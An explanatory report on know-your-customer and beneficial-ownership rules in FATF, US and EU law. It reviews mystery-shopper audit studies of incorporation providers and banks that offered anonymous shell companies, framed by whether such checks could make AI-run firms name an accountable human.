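# Know-your-customer rules and shell-company audit studies: can financial gatekeepers make AI-run firms name an accountable human?

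## What must banks and incorporation providers find out about a company's owners?

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a bank, or another business under the same legal duty, identifies a customer, verifies the identity and judges the risk of serving that customer. Governments introduced these checks to fight money laundering and later the financing of terrorism. When the customer is a person, the check mostly means looking at a passport. When the customer is a company, the bank or other business must also look for the beneficial owner, the living person who ultimately owns or controls the company, regardless of whose name is on its papers. Private businesses with this duty are called gatekeepers. They include banks and, in many countries, incorporation providers, which form and maintain companies for customers (official texts call them "trust or company service providers").

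The checks may also help make AI-run firms accountable. An AI-run firm is a company whose operating decisions come mainly from AI systems, but it still needs a legal form and usually a bank account. If gatekeepers reliably found the person behind every company, they would find one behind an AI-run firm too. That person might serve as its accountable human, meaning someone whom the authorities can identify, who can change what the firm does and who is legally responsible for it. Whether this could work depends first on what the law requires gatekeepers to find out, which is less than one might expect.

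### Why a company can hide its owner

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. It can own a building, sign a lease, sue and hold a bank account in its own name, and its business partners need never meet a shareholder. Its founding papers name its directors and usually its first shareholders, but a shareholder can be another company, perhaps registered abroad, whose own papers name a third company. Corporate groups routinely use such layers for tax, for borrowing, or to keep one business's debts away from another's assets. Anyone tracing a company's owners may therefore have to work through papers from several countries before reaching a human being.

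Shell companies make it harder to find out who is behind a company. A shell exists legally but has little or no business, staff or premises of its own. People set up many of them for harmless reasons, such as to hold a patent or a house, or to prepare a merger. An investigator who wants to know who is behind a bakery can go there and ask, but with a shell the investigator has only documents, and so relies heavily on what the bank or incorporation provider asked for when the company was new.

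Suppose four people want to set up a company called Alder Ltd. They go to an incorporation provider, which drafts the founding documents, files them with the government's company registry and often supplies a registered address or a nominee director (a person who holds the post on someone else's behalf). The provider is the first gatekeeper, and under the international standard it must identify its customer and look for the beneficial owner when it takes on the work. The registry then records the company's name, address and directors and issues a certificate of incorporation. In many countries it also collects a declaration of who the beneficial owners are.

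Alder can exist without a bank account, but it will struggle to make or receive payments. When it applies for one, the bank runs its own check on Alder, on anyone who signs for it and on the people who own or control it. International standards let a bank rely on checks that another regulated business has already done, though the bank stays responsible if those checks were inadequate. After opening the account, the bank monitors its payments.

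The chain of businesses that must ask about owners is shorter in the United States. The American bank rule covers banks, securities broker-dealers, mutual funds and certain futures brokers, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN grants exceptive relief to streamline beneficial ownership verification requirements*. It does not cover incorporation providers, so a bank is usually the first business with a legal duty to ask an American company who its owners are.

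### The international standard

Most of these duties go back to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and grades countries on them. FATF adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). The Recommendations are not law by themselves, so countries write them into their own statutes, and evaluators then examine the result. FATF's network covers more than 200 jurisdictions. At its June 2026 meeting, FATF adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye and removed Algeria and Namibia from its list of countries under increased monitoring (FATF, 2026). Being on that list can make foreign banks wary of a country's customers, which gives governments a reason to comply.

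FATF Recommendation 10 sets out the main requirements. A financial institution must identify its customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent documents or data. It must also identify the beneficial owner and take "reasonable measures" to verify that person's identity. If the customer is a company, the institution must understand its ownership and control structure. It must learn what the customer wants the account for, then keep checking transactions against what it knows of the customer's business. The softer wording on verifying beneficial owners matters because a company is only a legal entity, and its beneficial owner is the person anyone would want to find.

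Recommendation 22 extends the same duties to certain businesses outside finance. It covers incorporation providers when they form a company, supply a director or an address, or act as a nominee shareholder. It also covers lawyers and accountants when they do comparable work for a client.

FATF Recommendations 24 and 25 require governments to ensure that authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who owns and controls companies (Recommendation 24) and trusts (Recommendation 25). In a trust, one person hands property to another to hold for the benefit of a third. FATF tightened the company standard in March 2022, adding definitions of nominees and of the people who instruct them, and tightened the trust standard in February 2023.

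A gatekeeper that suspects it is handling the proceeds of crime must report this to the national financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects and analyses such reports. In the United States, it files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The gatekeeper may not tell the customer about the report. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the bloc's new anti-money-laundering law, also requires a bank to skip checking a manager's identity if the check might alert the customer to the bank's doubts about the ownership. The bank must then record the steps it took instead. A gatekeeper that cannot complete its checks must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and consider filing a report.

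The amount of checking required depends on the risk, which regulators call the risk-based approach. A plumbing firm with one local owner may get a light check, while a shell company with owners in several countries should get a heavy one. Under the EU regulation, a bank must update its information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else. FATF's February 2025 revision requires countries to allow and encourage simpler measures where the risk is low. The approach saves effort on low-risk customers, but it also leaves banks and incorporation providers to judge the risk of customers who pay them fees.

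### Who counts as a beneficial owner

FATF's test for identifying a company's owners has three steps. The gatekeeper first looks for living people with a controlling ownership interest. FATF lets countries set the threshold and offers 25 percent as an example, which many have adopted. If nobody holds enough, or if there is doubt that the large shareholders are really in charge, the gatekeeper looks for anyone who controls the company by other means, such as a contract or a family tie. If it finds nobody, it identifies the senior managing official, typically the chief executive. This last step is needed more often than it might seem, because at a 25 percent threshold no more than four people can qualify through their shares, and in a company with five equal owners nobody does.

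The American rule dates from 2016 and goes by the name of the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule. It has two tests, or "prongs", and a bank applies both every time. The ownership prong covers each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company's equity. The control prong covers one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a chief executive or a general partner. The first can produce anything from no names to four; the second always produces one. So an ordinary company that opens an American account has to put forward at least one human being, even if no shareholder comes near a quarter. (Some customers, listed companies among them, are exempt.)

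The EU regulation will apply from 10 July 2027, according to the law firm William Fry. Its Article 51, *Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities* (2024), defines beneficial owners as people who have an ownership interest in the company or control it. It requires gatekeepers to look for control by other means "independently of and in parallel to" ownership. This is stricter than FATF's cascade, which lets a gatekeeper stop once it finds a convincing large shareholder.

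Article 52, *Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024), sets the ownership test at 25 percent or more of the shares, the voting rights or any other ownership interest, including a right to a share of the profits. The older European threshold was above 25 percent, so someone with exactly a quarter fell outside it, according to the law firm KG Legal. By July 2029 the European Commission has to assess whether riskier categories of company need a lower threshold, normally 15 percent at most. KG Legal gives mining as an example of such a category.

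The regulation defines control as the ability to exercise "significant influence and impose relevant decisions" within the company. A person has control if they hold 50 percent plus one of the shares or votes, have the right to appoint or remove most of the board, hold a share with a relevant veto attached, or have the power to decide how the company distributes its profits. Informal agreements, family relationships and nominee arrangements can also amount to control, depending on the case.

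If a bank has tried everything and still has no beneficial owner, the European regulation requires it to record that, then identify all the company's senior managing officials and verify their identities. The company must state that it has no beneficial owner, or could not determine one, and explain why. American banks record a manager from the start and count that person as a beneficial owner, whereas European banks record managers in place of an owner only after the search has failed.

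EU rules treat trusts separately because nobody holds shares in a trust. A trust's beneficial owners are normally the people who put property into it, the trustees, any protectors (people with powers to supervise the trustees), the beneficiaries and anyone else in ultimate control, with no minimum stake. If the trust holds a large enough stake in a company, these people also count as beneficial owners of the company. The American rule requires less information, since a bank only has to take the trustee's name when a trust owns 25 percent or more of a company.

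### How hard the bank must look, and what changed in 2026

An American bank may rely on what a company says about its owners unless the bank knows of facts that would reasonably call that information into question. The bank must verify the identities of the people the company names, but FinCEN said when it adopted the rule that the bank need not verify that they own the company.

The EU regulation requires more. The bank must be satisfied that it knows who the beneficial owner is. It must check the government's ownership register as well as its other sources, and if the register differs from what the bank has found, the bank must normally report the discrepancy within 14 days. It must also record the names of nominee shareholders and directors and their status as nominees.

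On 13 February 2026, FinCEN issued an order relaxing the American rule so that banks no longer have to identify and verify a company's owners each time it opens another account. According to *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, banks must still do so when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures require it. The order spares banks tiresome repetition, but it also removes a routine check that might have revealed a change of owner, and the American rule has no fixed interval for repeating the check, like Europe's five years.

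On 17 November FinCEN proposed writing that relief into the rule itself, along with two changes that follow from an executive order on immigration and financial risk. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), banks could ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors warranted it, and they could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The bank regulator FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal as a way to strengthen risk-based checks, but none of the three changes would require a bank to check whether the named owner really owns anything. *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the federal government has dropped most of its own collection of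 ownership data. That makes the banks' files more important.

The EU's main anti-money-laundering regulation has not changed, but the detailed standards under it are still being developed. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) consulted in February on technical standards for customer checks. AMLA's *Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) covers the information that gatekeepers must collect in standard, simplified and enhanced checks. These standards will bind gatekeepers once adopted, but they cannot amend the regulation, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff notes in *AMLR is approaching*.

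### Who must be named: a worked example

Alder Ltd's four founders own it through two holding companies. Birch Holdings owns 60 percent of Alder, and Cedar Holdings owns the other 40 percent. Ana owns 70 percent of Birch and Ben owns 30 percent. Chloe owns 60 percent of Cedar and David owns 40 percent.

The EU regulation's basic method is to multiply the stakes along each chain and, if a person appears in more than one chain, add the results. Ana's indirect stake is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42 percent. Ben's is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percent. Chloe's is 0.60 × 0.40, or 24 percent, and David's is 0.40 × 0.40, or 16 percent. By multiplication alone, only Ana reaches 25 percent.

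Article 54 of the regulation changes the answer for structures that combine control at one layer with an ownership interest at another. A person who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in the customer is a beneficial owner. Chloe controls Cedar because she holds more than half of it, and Cedar has a 40 percent interest in Alder, so she counts even though her indirect interest in Alder is only 24 percent. A person with an ownership interest in a company that controls the customer is also a beneficial owner. Ben has a 30 percent interest in Birch, which controls Alder, so he counts with an indirect interest of 18 percent. David has a large minority stake in a company that does not control Alder, so he does not count.

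| Person | Stake in holding company | Indirect stake in Alder | EU regulation | US ownership prong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% of Birch | 42% | Named | Named |
| Ben | 30% of Birch | 18% | Named | Not named |
| Chloe | 60% of Cedar | 24% | Named | Not named |
| David | 40% of Cedar | 16% | Not named | Not named |

An American bank that multiplied the stakes in the usual way would record Ana as an owner and one manager under the control prong. The manager might be Ana herself or an employee who owns nothing. A European bank would record three owners.

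Until July 2027, who counts as an owner also depends on the country within Europe. William Fry attributes the reform partly to inconsistencies in how member states calculate indirect ownership. According to Deloitte Legal, current German practice does not allow stakes from different levels to be multiplied and generally requires a holding of more than 50 percent at each level, so Ben, with 30 percent of Birch, would not qualify.

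If a side agreement gave David the right to appoint most of Alder's board, David would be a beneficial owner under the EU regulation even with only 16 percent of the shares, or none. The bank could not learn this by calculating ownership percentages. It would have to see the agreement or be told about it.

### Existence, ownership and direction

A completed check on Alder could establish that Ana exists, that Ana owns a large part of the company, or that Ana directs what it does. A gatekeeper needs different evidence for each of these facts.

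The easiest thing to verify is that the named person exists. A passport or secure electronic identity links a name to a living person, and both systems require this kind of check. But the check proves nothing about Alder, because a real person with a genuine passport can be named on the form of a company that belongs to someone else.

To establish who owns a company, a bank needs share registers, the papers of Birch and Cedar, and some confidence that nobody holds shares for another person. The American rule mostly lets the bank rely on the customer's word. The European rule requires it to look further, but much of what it checks, including the register, starts with a statement by the company. A bank could meet every requirement of the regulation and still record the wrong owner, even though its documents are consistent.

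Both sets of rules require the least information about who directs the company. The European definition of control covers what a person is able to impose, which is sensible when an owner might be hiding, but that person need not be making the decisions. The American control prong comes closer because it requires someone with significant responsibility for managing the company, but it requires only one such person, and the customer supplies the name. If Ana, Ben and Chloe handed Alder's purchasing, pricing and hiring to an AI system and stopped reading its reports, they would still hold the same shares and votes, and a European bank applying the ownership and control tests would record the same three names.

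## What happened when researchers asked for anonymous shell companies?

Such rules help only if gatekeepers ask the questions they require. Incorporation providers are a good place to check, because they usually meet the customer before any bank does. Researchers have tested them with audit studies, field experiments in which they pose as customers and vary what they say to see how real businesses respond. Surveys are of little use, since a provider that skips the checks is unlikely to admit it. The audits test only whether a provider will form a company for somebody it has not identified at all. That is a much more basic test than whether the provider asks who owns or runs the company.

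### A small study under the researcher's own name

Sharman (2010), in *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, describes an early audit he carried out alone, by emailing 54 providers in 22 countries. Sharman, a political scientist then at Griffith University in Australia, used his real name. He said he wanted a company for an international consulting project, and he stressed confidentiality and low taxes. He based these details on official reports on financial crime and interviews in the trade, where consulting fees often came up as a cover for dirty money. He counted an offer as anonymous if the provider would go ahead with contact details and a payment card but no supporting document, and not if it required a notarised copy of his passport.

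Forty-five providers offered to form a company, 17 of them without identification. Twenty-four of the 28 providers in offshore centres, the small jurisdictions usually called tax havens, required identification, compared with only four of the 17 in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The 13 OECD providers that did not require it were all four American providers, seven British, one Canadian and one Spanish.

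Four American firms are too few to represent the country, and Sharman acknowledged the limits of his sample. But he argued that its bias probably made the industry look stricter than it was. He had found most of his providers through advertisements, trade directories and search engines, and firms that advertise are visible to regulators as well as customers. Firms that rely on private introductions might well be laxer. This is plausible, but an audit that starts from public listings can't test it.

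### How the large experiment worked

In 2012 *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reported an experiment with about 70 times as many providers. The team sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. No master list of incorporation providers exists, because many countries do not license them, so the team built its own by searching Google for phrases such as "company formation" in every country. The list held 1,785 firms in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. All but 63 of the American firms went into a separate experiment, and those 63 joined the international one.

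The customers were 21 invented consultants. In the baseline email, which the team called the placebo, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand, and had a common male name from that country. He said that his business was growing, that he wanted to limit his taxes and legal liability, and that he valued confidentiality. He asked what a company would cost and what identification the provider would need. The team put two small English mistakes in the email if the consultant was not a native speaker.

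The other emails kept this frame and added a mention of the FATF standard or of penalties, an offer of extra money, or a background that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. The team assigned the emails to firms at random, as in a drug trial. With enough firms in each group, the groups are alike on average in size, honesty and everything else, so a difference in their answers comes from the email.

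*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analyses part of the international data and describes the method in more detail. The team randomised separately within tax havens, OECD countries and developing countries, and by whether the provider was a law firm or a specialist incorporator, so that each type of email went to a similar mix of providers. It also wrote 33 versions of the text, because a firm that forwarded a suspicious email to a colleague might otherwise have recognised a template. The consultant wrote again if a provider didn't reply, and repeated the question about identification if the reply ignored it.

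Two people independently coded every reply, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. The table shows the codes and the results for 7,146 of the approaches, as tallied in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022).

| Code | What the provider did | Share of approaches | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | Never answered | 60.5% | |
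| Refusal | Turned the customer down | 10.5% | 27% |
| Compliant | Asked for certified or notarised photo identification | 9.7% | 25% |
| Partly compliant | Asked for some identification, uncertified | 10.2% | 26% |
| Noncompliant | Asked for no identity documents | 8.7% | 22% |

### How often providers asked for nothing

When firms replied to a stranger, they offered an anonymous company 22 percent of the time. The rate per approach, which also counts unanswered emails, was 8.7 percent, or roughly one offer for every 11 or 12 enquiries.

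Findley and colleagues lead with the finding that 48 percent of replies did not ask for proper identification. That figure combines firms that asked for no identification with firms that asked for a document but did not insist on a certified copy. FATF requires reliable and independent evidence of identity, which the team interpreted strictly to mean notarised copies. A plain scan of a passport is easier to fake, but it usually gives an investigator a name and a photograph to start from. The 22 percent of replies that asked for no identification is therefore more useful for judging whether a human can be found behind a company.

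The 22 percent figure combines two samples with very different rates. Among firms that replied, 16.5 percent in the international sample and 41.5 percent in the American sample asked for no documents. American firms sent 24 percent of all replies but 44 percent of those that asked for no documents.

As a share of all emails sent, the results are almost the same in the two samples, at 8.4 percent internationally and 9.2 percent in the United States, because 77 percent of the American emails got no answer, against 49 percent of the international ones. Many American providers probably serve only local customers and have no interest in a Danish consultant. A foreigner seeking an anonymous American company would have received few replies, but a good deal of help from the providers who did reply. One of them wrote, "All that you need to do is to provide the name you want."

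### Tax havens asked more often than rich countries

Sharman's odd result about geography held up. The first three rows below come from the international emails that Allred and colleagues analysed. The last row comes from the American experiment, which used a somewhat different set of emails, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little.

| Location of provider | No reply | No identification, per approach | No identification, per reply | Certified identification, per approach |
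|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 33.5% | 4.8% | 7% | 36.5% |
| OECD countries | 46.6% | 13.1% | 25% | 13.3% |
| Developing countries | 55.5% | 7.9% | 18% | 9.6% |
| United States (own sample) | 77.3% | 9.2% | 41.5% | 0.3% |

Providers in tax havens replied to a larger share of the researchers' inquiries than providers elsewhere, and their replies usually asked for a certified passport copy. They asked for one nearly three times as often as providers in OECD countries, a group that includes the governments that wrote the rules. Allred and colleagues suggest that outside scrutiny pushed the havens into asking for identification.

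Whether poor countries outperformed rich ones depends on the measure. Providers in developing countries were less likely than those in OECD countries to offer a company without requiring identification, but they were also somewhat less likely to demand certified documents, and more of them never replied. These results support little more than the claim that poor countries did no worse, though the team concluded that they did better and sensibly inferred that enforcing the rule cannot be very expensive.

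The samples for individual countries are small. Findley and colleagues ranked every country that received at least 25 emails, and in eight of them, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and Denmark, no provider offered a company without identification. But if a country's true rate of such offers were 11 percent, 25 emails would still turn up none about one time in twenty. The United States' low ranking is more reliable because its sample was so large. American incorporation services, as distinct from law firms, came second to last, ahead of only Kenya. Britain, Canada and Australia were also near the bottom.

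In the United States, only 17 percent of business law firms replied, compared with 56 percent of incorporation services, which were especially unlikely to ask for documents. Providers in eleven states never offered a company without identification, though in some states, such as Utah, this was mostly because they refused or did not reply. Compliance was among the worst in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada, where providers are the most likely to sell companies to foreigners. Ten replies in the whole American experiment included a request for certified identification.

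Most of these American firms fell short of the FATF standard without breaking the law, because the United States had not made the standard a legal duty for incorporation providers. The American result therefore mostly shows what providers do when they are not required to ask for identification. Findley and colleagues note that several countries that license and supervise their providers had near-perfect compliance records, which suggests that the rule works where governments apply it to the firms that form companies.

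FATF's evaluators had graded 162 countries on the recommendation that extends customer checks to incorporation providers, rating 114 non-compliant and none fully compliant. Allred and colleagues compared these grades with how each country's providers answered their email, and found that the grades predicted virtually nothing. The grade for beneficial-ownership information did slightly better but explained less than 4 percent of the variation.

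An index of each country's laws predicts providers' behaviour better than FATF's grades do. Findley, Gullo and colleagues built one for 61 jurisdictions, covering rules such as those on customer checks and suspicious-transaction reports, and compared the 2010 scores with the results of the experiment. The scores accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in providers' behaviour. The team calls this a relatively strong relationship, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The United States was the most important outlier because its laws were far better than its providers' behaviour. The gap between law and practice was widest in OECD countries generally, according to *Corruption, Shell Companies and Financial Secrecy*, a report from GI-ACE, the research programme that paid for the index.

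### Warnings, money and suspicious customers

The randomised part of the experiment was meant to reveal what makes a provider ask. The table below gives the results for each email.

| Email | Emails sent | No reply | No identification, per approach | No identification, per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International sample** | | | | |
| Placebo | 1,118 | 44.9% | 8.7% | 16% |
| Cites the FATF rule | 391 | 48.6% | 9.0% | 17% |
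| Cites the rule and penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15% |
| Offers to pay extra | 381 | 49.9% | 6.0% | 12% |
| Suggests corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 8.9% | 19% |
| Suggests terrorist financing | 425 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 13% |
| **American sample** | | | | |
| Placebo | 829 | 72.6% | 11.1% | 43% |
| Cites the FATF rule | 549 | 76.0% | 9.8% | 42% |
| Cites enforcement by the tax authority | 553 | 79.9% | 7.6% | 38% |
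| Suggests corruption | 533 | 78.2% | 10.1% | 47% |
| Suggests terrorist financing | 557 | 82.2% | 5.7% | 35% |

The per-approach column is more reliable for comparing emails. Randomisation makes the groups of firms that received each email similar, but the groups that chose to reply may differ. If a frightening email deters careful firms from replying, the firms that do reply will look more careless even though no firm has changed its standards. The per-reply column still helps show where a change came from.

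**Telling providers about the global standard** in the customer's email made no measurable difference to whether they followed it in either sample, even though roughly 70 percent of providers did not know of the standard when surveyed after the experiment. This result fits poorly with a common theory of international law, which holds that most actors follow rules they know about and that violations come largely from ignorance.

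Threats reduced offers without identification only when the customer named a body with real power over the provider. FATF cannot fine company agents, and mentioning penalties under its standard moved the international rate of such offers from 8.7 to 7.6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The American email named the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, and the rate fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent, a statistically significant drop. Demands for certified identification stayed near zero and outright refusals fell slightly, but the share of firms that did not reply rose by seven points, so the mention of the tax authority seems to have led some firms to ignore the email.

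Appealing to conscience did no better than citing FATF. In that email, the consultant wrote that both sides were reputable businessmen who wanted to do the right thing, but still asked to keep his details private. Offers without identification came to 9.8 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the placebo in the same analysis, and the difference was not significant.

These averages don't show how providers in tax havens reacted, which Allred and colleagues had planned in advance to examine. When an email mentioned penalties, the share of haven providers who asked for certified identification fell from 40 to 24 percent, and the share who didn't reply rose from 35 to 45 percent. When an email appealed to doing the right thing, refusals rose from 6 to 14 percent. The fall in certified identification and the rise in refusals remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.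 In OECD countries, no email changed responses significantly. Haven providers apparently noticed when a customer knew the rule and wanted to avoid it, and many of them backed away.

When the customer offered to pay a premium for confidentiality, demands for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent of approaches. Offers that required no identification also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent, though this second change could be chance. Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of providers can be bribed to flout the rules. This claim is the hardest to square with the table, because offers without identification should have become more common if providers had been selling exemptions. A more cautious reading is that the money led some firms to ask for less paperwork and put others off.

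**Signs of corruption** came from a consultant who advised on government procurement and lived in a country with a very poor reputation, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea. Like all the consultants, he wanted secrecy. A provider taking a risk-based approach should have treated his request as a warning sign. Providers offered him a company without requiring identification 8.9 percent of the time, about as often as they did for the placebo consultants (8.7 percent).

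The team stresses the worse finding that he also faced fewer demands for certified documents, in 15.2 percent of approaches against 18.9 percent for the placebo. That finding looks weaker on inspection, because a simple comparison of the two proportions falls short of the usual 5 percent threshold for significance and he got fewer replies overall. Among providers who did answer, 33 percent demanded certified documents from him, against 34 percent for the placebo, so most of the fall comes from providers not replying. It is still a bad result for the risk-based approach that an obvious risk changed almost nothing about what the providers who replied asked for.

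**Signs of terrorist financing** had the largest effect. This consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Offers without identification fell from 8.7 to 5.4 percent internationally and from 11.1 to 5.7 percent in the United States. Much of the drop again came from providers not replying, and the rate of demands for documents also fell. According to the abstract of *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015), only the risk of terrorism and the mention of the Internal Revenue Service reduced offers of anonymous companies, and both also reduced compliance.

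The experiment cannot isolate what providers were reacting to, because the two suspicious profiles changed nationality, place of residence and line of work all at once. A firm that ignored the man from Yemen may have weighed the risk of terrorism, worried about sanctions, disliked Arabs or doubted that he would pay. Some results may also be due to chance, since five outcomes for nine non-placebo emails make 45 comparisons, of which about two would look significant by chance alone. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the terrorism result, which appears in both samples, but the smaller effects deserve less confidence.

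### Whether an emailed offer would have become a company

The team never bought a company in this experiment. After a provider stated its requirements, the consultant thanked it and said his needs had been met. A provider that wrote "no documents needed" in a sales email might still have asked for a passport on the order form.

In response, Allred and colleagues cite Sharman's earlier study, in which he pursued all 45 responding providers to the final step and incorporated three companies. No provider changed its requirements along the way. People in the trade also told the team that surprising a customer with new demands is bad for business. This evidence is decent but small, since only 17 of the 45 providers had offered to skip identification, and all of them were dealing with a real professor who used his real name.

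Silence made up three fifths of the outcomes and is harder to interpret. If most silent firms had ignored the email because it looked suspicious, the system would work much better than the 22 percent suggests. To find out, the team wrote to the silent firms again as a different consultant, who asked only whether they were still in business and taking customers, with no mention of tax or secrecy. Among firms that had never answered any email, 91 percent in the international sample and 92 percent in the American one ignored him too. Those firms were not screening for risk, and may instead have had dead mailboxes or no interest in foreign customers.

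The same data also show that some silence was caution. Silence rose from 45 percent for the placebo to 58 percent for the terrorism email, and since the emails went out at random, the extra 13 points must come from what the email contained. The follow-up counted only firms that had answered neither email, so it could not detect caution in firms that answered one and ignored the other. A fair reading is that most silence meant nothing, but a minority of it was refusal, and that minority grew as the customer appeared more dangerous.

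The experiment probably understates the problem, though nobody has measured by how much. The consultants were strangers who emailed in English from free webmail accounts, without an introduction, and some providers took them for swindlers. Real customers who arrive through a lawyer or a banker might meet more trust and fewer questions. The firms in the sample were also easy to find on Google, which makes them easy for regulators to find, and the team expects hidden firms to behave worse.

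A more basic limit is that the team coded a provider as compliant if it asked the enquirer for a certified passport copy. This coding could not distinguish a hired stand-in with a genuine passport from an honest owner. In their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, which shares the paper's title, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe a New Zealand case in which a name on the paperwork did not lead to those responsible. A court convicted a woman connected with a company-formation business on 74 counts of giving a false address, then released her when it became clear that she knew of no other crime. The same business had formed shell companies that a Mexican drug cartel used to launder money. Nielson and Sharman later studied such nominees directly in *Signatures for Sale*, using another exercise that sent thousands of enquiries to providers.

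### Checks by other methods

Journalists had tried the same thing on a smaller scale, including reporters at *USA Today* in 2007 and National Public Radio in 2012. As Findley and colleagues point out, none of these exercises covered more than a few dozen providers or varied the customer in a controlled way. They do have the advantage that some reporters completed the purchase.

The campaign group Global Witness tested lawyers in person. Its investigator took a hidden camera into New York law firms and posed as the adviser to an African government minister who wanted to bring suspect money into the United States. Nearly all the lawyers offered suggestions, and companies that would conceal the minister's name were prominent among them. None of the lawyers had taken him on as a client, however, and a first meeting, like an email exchange, does not show that a company would have been formed.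 The investigator also made no comparison visits with an innocuous story, so the test cannot show how much the lawyers' behaviour depended on the one he told.

Still, the visits help correct the email experiment on one point. American law firms looked fairly safe in that experiment because they left 83 percent of the messages unanswered, but lawyers who ignore a stranger's email may be quite forthcoming with a prospective client in their office.

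### The ethics of deceiving businesses

The researchers lied to the providers, who did not know they were taking part in research. An ethics board approved the design. The team defended the deception by the usual standard in American research, which requires that the burden on subjects be low, that nobody be harmed, that the benefits be substantial, and that no honest method be available.

The last condition is easy to accept here, since a survey about rule-breaking would mostly collect denials. At the 2012 paper's estimate of three to five minutes per reply, the roughly 2,800 replies took between 140 and 230 hours of other people's working time. Allred and colleagues later used five to ten minutes, which roughly doubles the total. That is a real imposition on small businesses, but a small one compared with the crimes that untraceable companies make possible. The team signed no documents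 in false names, which would have been an offence, and destroyed everything that could identify a firm.

Destroying the records protected the subjects, but it also meant that no regulator could follow up on a provider that had offered a company to an apparent financier of terrorism. The researchers probably had no choice, because exposing subjects to prosecution would have broken the rule against harming them. An academic audit can therefore describe an industry but cannot correct anyone in it, which a government running the same audit could also do.

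### The experiment ten years later

The original data are now old. FATF revised its standards in 2012, and Britain and the European Union have since introduced registries of beneficial owners. The same team therefore repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, approaching incorporation providers about 5,400 times. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes a larger experiment the team ran at the same time on bank accounts for shell companies.

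The providers had not improved since the first round. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, and demands for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. Among providers that replied, roughly a quarter now asked for no identification, up from 22 percent. Providers again took little notice of how risky the customer appeared to be.

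Findley, Gullo and colleagues are rightly cautious about this comparison. A gap of 1.3 points is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, but the two samples contain different firms. The second search was more thorough, and some providers had since closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak, while others had opened. American firms behave so differently from the rest that a change in their share alone could shift the total. The data are stronger evidence against a large improvement than for a decline.

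The coding may also have missed one reform, the creation of ownership registries. In a country with a new registry, the owner declares his name to the government, but the provider's reply still counts as noncompliant if it doesn't ask for a passport. The team notes that registries at the time did not require proof of identity either, so an unidentified customer could enter any name. It leaves open whether the fault lies in the study's design or in the registries.

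Providers in the United States did worst, and later law there has done little to fix the problem. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in 2025 an interim rule exempted domestic companies. Open Ownership's *Comment on the United States Corporate Transparency Act interim final rule 2025* (2025) criticised this change. Even before the exemption, the duty to report fell on companies, not on the providers that form them.

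## Do banks check more strictly than incorporation providers?

A shell company is of little use until it can send and receive money, which normally requires a bank account. If the bank asks who owns the company, it matters less whether the incorporation provider asked. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) calls banks the most important parties for the integrity of the financial system.

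Banks are also supervised more closely than incorporation providers. They need licences, face inspections and sometimes pay very large fines, while an incorporation provider may be one person with a website and no regulator. Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for American bank examiners, an examiner reads a bank's written procedures on beneficial owners. The examiner then checks whether staff followed them in a sample of accounts that companies have opened since May 2018.

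This supervision may not have been enough. The Panama Papers showed that banks had bought about 15,600 shell companies directly from Mossack Fonseca, 2,300 of them for HSBC alone, so some banks were customers of incorporation providers as well as a check on them. In his early solo audit, Sharman also tried to open bank accounts for his anonymous companies, but he had formed only three companies, far too few to judge banks worldwide.

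### An experiment on 5,000 banks

The team behind the shell-company experiment ran a much larger test of banks in 2020 and 2021, described in an early draft of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021). They started from the membership list of SWIFT, the network that carries the messages behind international bank transfers. The list covers some 34,000 banks and subsidiaries, and the team found email addresses for roughly 5,000, including all the headquarters and a random sample of branches in each country. The team sent each bank three emails at least three months apart, 15,563 in all. They also wrote to about 7,000 intermediaries, mostly incorporation providers, many of which help customers open accounts.

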